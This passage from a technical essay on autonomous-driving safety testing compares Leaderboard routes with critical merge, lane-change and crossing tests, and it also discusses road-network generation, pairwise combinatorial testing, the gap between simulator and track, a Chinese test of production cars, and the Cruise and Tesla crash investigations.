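The triggered situations have a similar problem. The four sets list about 1,500 of them, and 82% belong to five types that Li and colleagues call accidental, because either another road user breaks the rules, or the road or signals are abnormal. They argue that some of the resulting collisions are hard to avoid, since a pedestrian or cyclist moving at a constant speed can run into the side of the car.

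This argument is less convincing for pedestrians. On Longest6, MILE hit a pedestrian in 55 of 116 cases, InterFuser in 4 and Transfuser in 2. The pedestrian appears at least 12 m ahead, and MILE can stop from 5 m/s within 2.4 m. MILE could therefore probably have avoided most of these collisions, and leaving them out would hide a serious defect. To tell which collisions were avoidable, a tester would have to calculate the available room in each case, which the Leaderboard does not do.

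### What each method missed

The ego vehicles caused 79 collisions, 44 while following another vehicle and 27 while changing lanes. Only six happened at intersections with stop signs, yield signs or no signals, while one happened at a traffic light and one at a merge.

The critical tests produced crashes at the merge and the yield-sign crossing for all four autopilots. At the yield sign, none of the four ever waited correctly outside the critical zone. The Leaderboard recorded no collisions at such intersections for InterFuser and LMDrive.

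Random traffic rarely puts other cars at the distances that lead to crashes. At the merge from 4 m/s, for example, most of InterFuser's crashes fell within a range of distances less than 5 m wide, between those where it waited and those where it merged safely. Even if another car approached from a random distance within 100 m at every merge, fewer than one merge in 20 would fall within that range.

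Running a route only once also misses variation between runs. In one merge from a standstill, with the arriving vehicle at 11.3 m and the front vehicle at 400 m, five runs of InterFuser had four different outcomes. It merged safely twice, waited once, drove into the arriving vehicle once, and was hit by it once.

The Leaderboard in turn exposed failures that the critical tests could not. MILE ran 1.7 red lights per kilometre on Town05 Long, and LMDrive ran 2.9 on NEAT, mostly when the light had been red for some time. Transfuser ran 1.5 stop signs per kilometre on Town05 Long. All four systems left their lane on sharp bends. InterFuser ran out of time on 31 of the 120 routes because it often stopped for a red light in the middle of the road, well short of the junction, and waited there through several light changes.

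None of these failures requires a finely tuned gap, and a tester working from a list of conflicts might not think to look for them. Li and colleagues conclude that testing needs both ordinary and extreme cases. Their results support this, since the two methods had few findings in common apart from running red lights and LMDrive's tendency to leave its route.

The four cars' low top speeds weaken both sets of results. The Leaderboard's cyclist crosses the road at 10 m/s, faster than any of the cars can drive. In another triggered situation, a vehicle 25 m ahead drives at 10 m/s and then brakes hard before the next intersection. By then the ego vehicle is far behind, so it is tested on stopping behind a stationary car instead of reacting to sudden braking. In the critical tests, Transfuser is so slow that it needs 5 seconds to drive through the 20 m zone at the traffic light. This takes up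 the whole of the yellow and all-red phases, so it was right to wait every time.

### Why a short list might be enough

The case for a short list comes from *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Bozga and Sifakis. They argue that an autopilot only ever faces three kinds of configuration:

- On a plain road, it has to allow for obstacles ahead.
- At a merge, it has to give way to traffic on the road or lane it is joining.
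- At a crossing, it has to follow the rules for a junction that other vehicles can also enter.

A lane change counts as a merge. Any route is then a sequence of these configurations, however large the map.

The first step of the argument is to find a safe way of driving for each configuration, using the braking and acceleration functions from the merge calculation. The second is to show that these ways of driving remain safe when a route joins the configurations together. This requires, roughly, that the car enter each new configuration in a state from which it can still drive safely. For example, when a yield sign comes into view, the car must still have room to stop before the critical zone.

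Three assumptions keep the number of cases small. Safe driving depends on the type of road or junction and its signs, not on the rest of the map. The car needs to consider only what it can see, especially the nearest vehicles. Traffic rules give each vehicle its own space, so no vehicles collide if they all drive safely within their spaces.

Bozga and Sifakis apply this result to their own autopilot, which has a separate control policy for each configuration, and assume that another part of the system has solved perception. Li and colleagues use the result to justify testing autopilots that other people built. This is a bigger step because an end-to-end autopilot has no separate policy for merging, so a safe merge on one road may depend on features of the scene unrelated to the merge.

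The lane-change results suggest that a short list of road layouts can miss some of an autopilot's behaviour. On the straight two-lane road of the critical tests, neither MILE nor Transfuser ever changed lane. On the Leaderboard's routes, MILE caused 5 collisions while changing lane and Transfuser caused 14. A tester who relied on the straight road would have concluded that these autopilots never change lane, though the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

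The published tests also leave out part of the list. They cover merges, lane changes and crossings but have no separate layout for following another vehicle on a plain road, where the Leaderboard found more than half of the collisions that the ego vehicles caused.

### Roundabouts, blocked views and junctions close together

For this argument, a roundabout can be treated as a merge followed by a short road and an exit. Li and colleagues name it as one of the basic road patterns but do not test one. Roundabouts are difficult because an arriving vehicle may leave at the exit just before the ego vehicle's entry, so the ego vehicle cannot tell from the other vehicle's distance whether the two will meet. Assuming that the other vehicle always stays in the roundabout is safe but makes the ego vehicle wait needlessly. Random routes are unlikely to supply the missing tests, because Carla's ten built-in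 maps contain only two roundabouts, as Li and colleagues point out.

Limited visibility is a bigger problem. Bozga and Sifakis describe the view with two distances, one along the car's own route and one along the road it meets. To cross from a standstill at the yield sign, Apollo needs the arriving vehicle to be at least 120 m away. If a building limits the view to 60 m, a car that is still hidden when Apollo sets off can reach the zone in half the time Apollo needs to clear it. An autopilot that kept strictly to the conditions would never cross. Human drivers edge forward until they can see, but the oracle in the critical tests could count that as a violation. Those tests vary speeds and distances but not the view, so passing them does not show that an autopilot can handle limited visibility.

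Placing junctions close together makes the transition from one to the next harder. After the same crossing, Apollo needs about 15 m to stop, so if a second yield sign stands 10 m further on, it cannot accelerate fully through the first junction and still stop at the second. The formulas can handle this if the tester treats the second stop line as a stationary front vehicle. But an autopilot may pass the tests for each junction alone and still fail when the two are combined, because it starts to consider the second one too late.

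### Rotated maps and irrelevant cars

Li and colleagues produced failures just by rotating a passed test case on the map. This contradicts the assumption behind using a short list, that one example can stand for every junction of the same type. For an autopilot that uses cameras, the position of the sun and the buildings in the background may change the result.

With such an autopilot, each layout has to be tested in several orientations, so covering eight compass directions would turn the four layouts in the critical tests into 32. A tester could instead take 20 cases that the autopilot has passed and repeat each one rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which needs only 60 extra runs. If any verdict changes, the layouts on the list do not represent all others of their type.

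Extra vehicles raise the same problem. LMDrive waited because of a second arriving vehicle, which conflicts with the assumption that only the nearest vehicles matter, but waiting was at least cautious. InterFuser had lane-change collisions that depended on a front vehicle more than 300 m away, which is harder to justify.

Testers can turn such expectations into metamorphic relations, which state how the result should change, or stay the same, when the input changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses several for driving. One requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when the tester adds other road users. Under others, the car should slow down at night or when a vehicle appears ahead.

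Because the tester compares two runs, they do not need to know the correct steering angle. But this works only if the extra road user is irrelevant to how the car should steer. If the tester places a cyclist where the car was about to swerve, a good autopilot should steer differently, and under the relation this would count as a failure.

### Sorting a city's junctions by shape

A tester who doesn't trust a list of layouts drawn up by reasoning can take one from a real map. *Complexity controllable road network generation for virtual testing of autonomous driving* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the area inside the ring expressway of Xi'an, China. The map contains 11,665 crossroads and 21,078 T-junctions, merges and splits. Zhu and colleagues sorted these into 18 types by shape and road class, and added four types of plain road. For each type, they set the angles between the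 arms to typical values from the map. At a crossroads of two trunk roads, for example, the angles are 81, 87, 93 and 99 degrees.

One measure of a junction's complexity is the number of points where possible paths split, join or cross. At a T-junction of two-lane roads, traffic from each of the three arms can leave in two directions, which gives three splits and three joins. The paths also cross at three points, so the complexity is 9. A crossroads of two-lane roads has a complexity of 32, and a crossroads of two four-lane trunk roads has a complexity of 52.

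A program then joins 8 to 22 of these pieces into a road network. It shifts and rotates them to keep the connecting roads short, and applies a large penalty if any roads overlap. Zhu and colleagues produced 4,500 networks this way, at 15 levels of complexity. On these networks, a car drives 32.4% less distance than on real roads to meet the same number of pieces.

This saving is modest for common junctions. Sorting a map helps more with rare types, because the tester can go straight to them. If a layout makes up one junction in 500, a car on random routes has to pass about 1,500 junctions for a 95% chance of meeting it. With a junction every 200 m, that is 300 km, more than twice the length of all four sets of Leaderboard routes.

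But the sorting has to keep the rare types. The 22 types do not include roundabouts or junctions with five arms, and using typical angles excludes the most awkward crossroads. A tester could report full coverage of the 22 types without testing a junction where two roads meet at 40 degrees. Coverage also depends on whether the tester counts junctions or types. If a city has one roundabout among 1,000 junctions, leaving it out hardly changes the share of junctions covered, but lowers the share of types covered.

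It is also unclear whether the complexity score measures difficulty for an autopilot. Zhu and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly (absolute coefficient above 0.84) with the car's average speed and the time it spends driving uncomfortably. However, the test protocol set the speeds for each type of road in these drives, and more junctions make such a car brake and accelerate more often, whatever its autopilot can do. Their tests with another vehicle were a series of cut-ins on a straight section of expressway, so they do not show whether complex junctions cause more failures.

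The layout also limits which critical tests are possible. In these networks, each arm of a trunk-road junction is 102.5 m long, and the test speed is 60 km/h. At that speed, the arriving vehicle would need to be 90 m away for Apollo to cross from a standstill, a distance that just fits within the arm. Autoware accelerates more slowly and would need 124 m, so the arriving vehicle would have to start on the connecting road beyond the arm.

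### Covering every pair of factors

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors instead of a map. Many failures depend on only one or two factors, such as a left turn in the rain, so the tester includes every pair of values in at least one test.

Take three factors with three values each: the junction can be a T-junction, a crossroads or a roundabout, the car can turn left, go straight or turn right, and the conditions can be day, night or rain. There are 27 combinations. Each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, so there are also 27 pairs to cover. One test covers three of them, so at least nine tests are necessary, and these nine are enough:

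| Junction | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | day | night | rain |
| Crossroads | night | rain | day |
| Roundabout | rain | day | night |

Every junction appears once with every manoeuvre and once with every condition, and every manoeuvre appears once with every condition. The saving grows with the number of factors. A fourth factor with three values, such as the number of lanes, fits into the same nine tests, although the number of combinations rises to 81.

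*ComOpT* (2021), an earlier tool by a group that included two of the researchers behind the critical tests, builds such a list one test at a time. In its example, the first test is driving straight on a straight road in sunny weather, which covers three pairs of values. An optimisation program then looks for the test that adds the most new pairs and proposes a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which adds another three. The tester can rule out impossible combinations and can require the list to cover every group of three or more values instead of every pair. Each test takes place at a single junction or on a stretch of road without one, so this method does not cover closely spaced junctions either.

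*ComOpT* guarantees that each new test differs from all earlier ones in at least one category. This guarantee is weak, since two tests could differ only in the weather. Its guarantee to cover pairs is more useful, but doesn't extend to failures that occur only when three factors combine. The nine tests above cover nine of the 27 three-way combinations, so they would miss a failure that occurs only on left turns at roundabouts at night.

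Covering a pair once also leaves most of the distances and speeds within it untested. "Crossroads, turn left, night" specifies neither, so a single run with the arriving vehicle 200 m away would complete that test. To find crashes that occur only within a range of a few metres, the tester has to repeat the search near the critical values for each of the nine tests. If each search takes roughly 1,000 runs, as Apollo's merge did, the nine tests need about 9,000 runs, compared with 27,000 for all the combinations.

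## From simulator to track and road

The boundaries in the merge, lane-change and crossing tests all come from simulators, and a real car may behave differently at the same distances. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated selected test cases on a closed track in California to examine how well simulated results carry over.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

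The ego vehicle was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, which was released in January 2019 and is much older than the Apollo 8.0 used in the merge tests. It turned right at an intersection while its path was being crossed by a pedestrian who stopped partway and then walked on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stood still. On the track, the pedestrian was a dummy on a platform pulled across the road by a motor. For the simulator, Fremont and colleagues built a detailed copy of the track from laser scans and photographs.

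Their oracle marked a run as failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its sides are 0.95 m from it, so in a failed run the car could have hit the pedestrian or driven past with more than a metre to spare.

Of 1,294 simulated test cases, 2% failed. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases for the track and ran them 23 times in total.

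| Result in the simulator | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 8 runs that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were also unsafe in physical tests, and 14 of the 15 that were safe in simulation were safe again. If the simulated result had no bearing on the physical one, at least five of the six runs that were physically unsafe would fall among those eight less than 1% of the time. But eight runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate at which unsafe results recur could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

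In one run, the car braked for the pedestrian, inched forward several times during the hesitation, and hit the dummy. It could have avoided the collision by staying where it was. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data and found that Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and going first, much as the later version did when it entered the yield-sign crossing and then stopped.

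### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

The distances matched less well than the verdicts. In one test case, the car stayed 4.8 m from the pedestrian in the simulator, but between 3.4 and 14.4 m in five runs on the track. In another, the car stayed 5.9 m away in the simulator but came within 1.9 m on the track.

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person started it by hand after a countdown. GPS errors also shifted the car's starting position. Other differences arose because the simulator's artificial sensor data did not match the real data and because Apollo ran on different computers.

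To reduce the effect of the equipment, Fremont and colleagues took measurements from several track runs and used them to simulate each run five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. They computed the largest deviation between pairs of drives, on a scale where a shift of 1 m or a delay of 1 second counts as 1. This deviation averaged 5 to 11 between a track run and its simulations, and 1 to 4 between repeats of the same simulation. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

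Errors of this size matter for the merge test failures that occur only in a narrow range of positions. The strip in which Apollo crashes from a standstill is at most 10 m wide, and an arriving vehicle at 80 km/h crosses it in 0.45 seconds. If a person started that vehicle half a second late, the test would miss the strip. A track test could confirm that Apollo sometimes pulls out too late, but locating the strip would require automatic timing.

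Testers also cannot repeat a whole sweep on a track. Setting up the pedestrian test took about eight people half a day, and 25 runs took another half-day. At that rate, the 1,002 runs of Apollo's merge sweep would take about 20 days of driving. The equipment also limits which tests can be run. The simulator had found more unsafe cases in which the pedestrian set off late, but Fremont and colleagues left them out because they were hard to stage.

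Testing a real car in simulated traffic removes the timing problem. Liu and colleagues used this method in their 2026 track test, in which a simulated car ran a red light. But a real camera cannot detect a simulated car, so such a test leaves out perception unless the tester feeds in artificial sensor data. In the pedestrian test, a perception failure caused the only collision.

### Thirty-six production cars on closed Chinese roads

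In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi tested cars on sale in China in 15 dangerous situations. It closed a highway for six of them and used a large roundabout and a stretch of city road for the other nine. Dongchedi needed public roads because some of the cars' driving systems do not work fully anywhere else. It staged the hazards with moving cars, mock vehicles and mannequins.

ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports 44 passes in 183 highway runs (24%), so at most 139 of those runs can have ended in a crash. In the city, 26 cars passed 103 of 233 runs (44%). The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives 216 crashes, but this is 36 cars multiplied by six highway situations.

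About half of the situations resemble the layouts in the simulator tests. The descriptions of the city situations come from Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

| Layout | What Dongchedi staged |
|---|---|
| Cut-in, highway | A car joins from a ramp and cuts across the lanes in front of the ego vehicle, which has a guardrail on its left |
| Lane change, highway | Roadworks close the ego vehicle's lane, once with a truck partly blocking the next lane at night |
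| Merge, city | The ego vehicle enters the roundabout while a stopped car hides an approaching one |
| Merge, city | The ego vehicle has to move left through a line of cars in the roundabout |
| Cut-in, city | A scooter leaves a group of scooters and moves into the ego vehicle's lane |
| Junction, city | At a T-junction without signals, a car turns left in front of the ego vehicle |
| Junction, city | The ego vehicle turns left across the path of a scooter and then a pedestrian |

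The scooter's cut-in had a failure rate of 62%. In the roundabout, six cars failed to move left and kept circling, which is a loss of performance, not a safety failure. Two cars avoided a collision at the roundabout entry by behaving incorrectly. A Xiaomi stopped because it could not interpret the situation, and a Tesla Model 3 drove into the lane for bicycles and pedestrians. An oracle that checked only for collisions would have passed both cars.

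### Repeatability and fairness

Each car had one attempt at each situation, according to Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*. There was at least one exception, since Electrek describes a second try by the Model 3 at the roundabout, in which it took the correct lane and yielded.

One attempt at each situation is too few to rank the cars. The Tesla Model 3 and Model X came first on the highway with five passes out of six, but each failed a different situation. Two identical cars, each with an 80% chance of passing any situation, would also get different results in about two of the six. Chance could explain the difference between the two Teslas, although they differ in weight and brakes. A car with an 80% chance of passing each situation would pass all six only about a quarter of the time.

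Critics objected that Dongchedi had changed the speed and following distance between models, and some suspected human interference or blocked sensors. Others called the situations too extreme. Dongchedi replied that conditions were the same for every car, that the results applied only to these situations, and that it had not intended a ranking.

The complaint about speeds and distances is the most serious because it affects whether the failures were avoidable. At least one car got through each highway situation safely, but this is only weak evidence that another car could have done so if it was driving faster or closer to the vehicle ahead. Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely before a crash. Where the car itself had set that distance, the mistake came before the hazard appeared, as with a car that approaches a traffic light too fast to stop.

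The complaint about extreme situations is weaker because roadworks, a scooter changing lane and a car turning across a junction are ordinary events. A test of rare hazards also does not have to represent average driving.

A newer protocol, ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026), scores highway merging with and without another vehicle in the way. This distinguishes a system that cannot merge at all from one that has trouble with traffic. Li and colleagues needed the same comparison to find out why MILE never changed lane.

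### What changes when a driver is supposed to be watching

All 36 cars have Level 2 driver-assistance systems, so the driver has to supervise the system and take over if it makes a mistake. China's public security ministry said the day the video was released that no car on sale in the country counts as autonomous.

Dongchedi tested what the system does if the driver does nothing. An attentive driver would prevent some of the crashes, so the failure rates are not crash rates. It would also be unfair to require a Level 2 system to handle these situations by itself, as a robotaxi must handle a merge, because a Level 2 system has done its job if it hands control back in good time. A robotaxi has no driver to take over.

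A tester of a Level 2 system has to ask whether the driver, as well as the car, could have avoided the failure. A car that drifts slowly towards a parked truck may give the driver several seconds to react. One that suddenly sets off at a red light gives much less time, and a driver who has watched it stop correctly many times may not be ready.

### Cruise's left turn

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. A Toyota Prius approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, but changed lane and drove straight on, as AP's *Cruise Updates Software for Autonomous Vehicles After Wreck* describes. The Prius was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Cruise's software had predicted that it would turn right into the robotaxi's path.

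Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, its filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a safety feature called the reflexive planner made the robotaxi brake hard during the turn. The Prius then hit it, injuring two people. In another recall document, Cruise notes that the police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise still stopped all such turns, reduced the area where its cars drove, and reintroduced the turns gradually after a software update on 6 July.

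The recall covered 80 vehicles, and The Washington Times (2022) reported its completion on 1 September. Cruise later had to recall its software again for unexpected braking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) states that NHTSA requested this recall to close an investigation.

A generated test could have contained the 2022 crash only if it allowed the oncoming driver to break the rules. Li and colleagues' method assumes that arriving vehicles keep to the speed limit, so it excludes this crash. In the earlier left-turn example, Apollo needed about 4 seconds to clear the intersection. In that time, an oncoming car covers 45 m at 25 mph and 72 m at 40 mph, so a 60 m gap is long enough only if the driver obeys the limit.

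Generators that control the other vehicle throughout the run could produce both the speeding and the late change of direction. The test would also have to include Cruise's prediction software, because a planner that received the Prius's true path would not have made the same mistake.

The choice of oracle also matters here. A tester using Li and colleagues' rule against stopping in the critical zone could have caught the hard braking even in runs where the other car missed the robotaxi. Waiting for a collision would have taken much longer. Cruise's cars had made 123,560 of these turns before the crash, so a simulation of ordinary traffic with the same crash rate would need about 370,000 turns for a 95% chance of at least one crash.

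### Tesla and red lights

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which is a Level 2 system despite its name. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles, in at least some cases after first coming to a complete stop.

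The investigation is a preliminary evaluation and has not established a defect. NHTSA later counted at least 80 violations and asked Tesla for data by 19 January 2026, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. In March 2026, Electrek reported that the investigation was still running. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation, into the system's performance in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage.

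The test case for this failure is simple and needs no finely tuned gap. The ego vehicle stands at a red light, and the oracle checks that it stays there. The yellow-light tests did not include this case, so they also missed InterFuser's tendency to drive through red lights.

But simulating a single junction might not have been enough. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the problem was repeatable. If something about that intersection confused the system, a tester would have had to simulate the intersection itself, as Fremont and colleagues did with their track, or vary the position and appearance of the signals. Tesla has since taken action at this intersection, and a repeat test there would show whether the action worked, but not whether the same failure can occur at a similar intersection elsewhere.

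### Fatal crashes with too little data to rebuild

US car makers have to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, matched one of these reports to a crash in Batavia, Illinois, on 25 March 2026. A Tesla turning left at 24 mph collided with an oncoming pickup truck that had priority, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Tesla reported the system as "Verified Engaged".

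The Tesla was making an ordinary left turn across oncoming traffic, and the published account doesn't mention the other driver breaking any rules. Any generator that includes this manoeuvre could produce a similar scenario. But to reconstruct the actual crash, a tester would need the software version and the truck's speed and distance when the Tesla began to turn. Tesla holds video and other data from the crash, but had the software version and the description of events redacted as confidential.

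The same problem arises with a crash at a stop sign in New Jersey in July 2025. According to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla again reported the system as engaged. If the system failed to detect the sign, a simulator that gives the autopilot a map with the sign marked would hide the fault. If it detected the sign but misjudged the other car, a critical test of the crossing might have revealed the error. The public record does not show which of these happened, or what the driver did in the last seconds.

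### What one car maker does in practice

Few published accounts describe how developers test, so the workshops Song and colleagues held with practitioners are useful even though they cover only one car maker. Its engineers already use real driving data and some statistical methods from research, including subset simulation, but they find the statistical methods hard to apply when a scenario has many parameters.

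Many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, and its tools cannot yet search or alter all of them freely. This limits critical testing, because a tester who wants to move an arriving vehicle from 60 m to 55 m needs an editable scenario. The other cars in a recording also cannot respond if the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did. The company is moving towards simulations in which surrounding traffic reacts.

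The engineers preferred generators that learn from real traffic or limit how other vehicles may behave. They doubted the value of methods that look for any broken requirement, such as speeding, because the resulting scenarios can be unrealistic. They were more interested in a method that changes a pedestrian's clothing to confuse the autopilot. They had seen real systems miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background, a problem that testing a range of distances and speeds would not find.

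The engineers also considered it important to know how far to trust a simulator. Five of them rated 12 open questions for importance and urgency, and how to validate simulations and manage the gap between simulation and reality scored 4.20 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both at 4.40, a difference that one rater could make by adding a single point. The engineers also wanted a common framework for comparing generators, so that they could test different methods on the same autopilot before rebuilding their tools around one.
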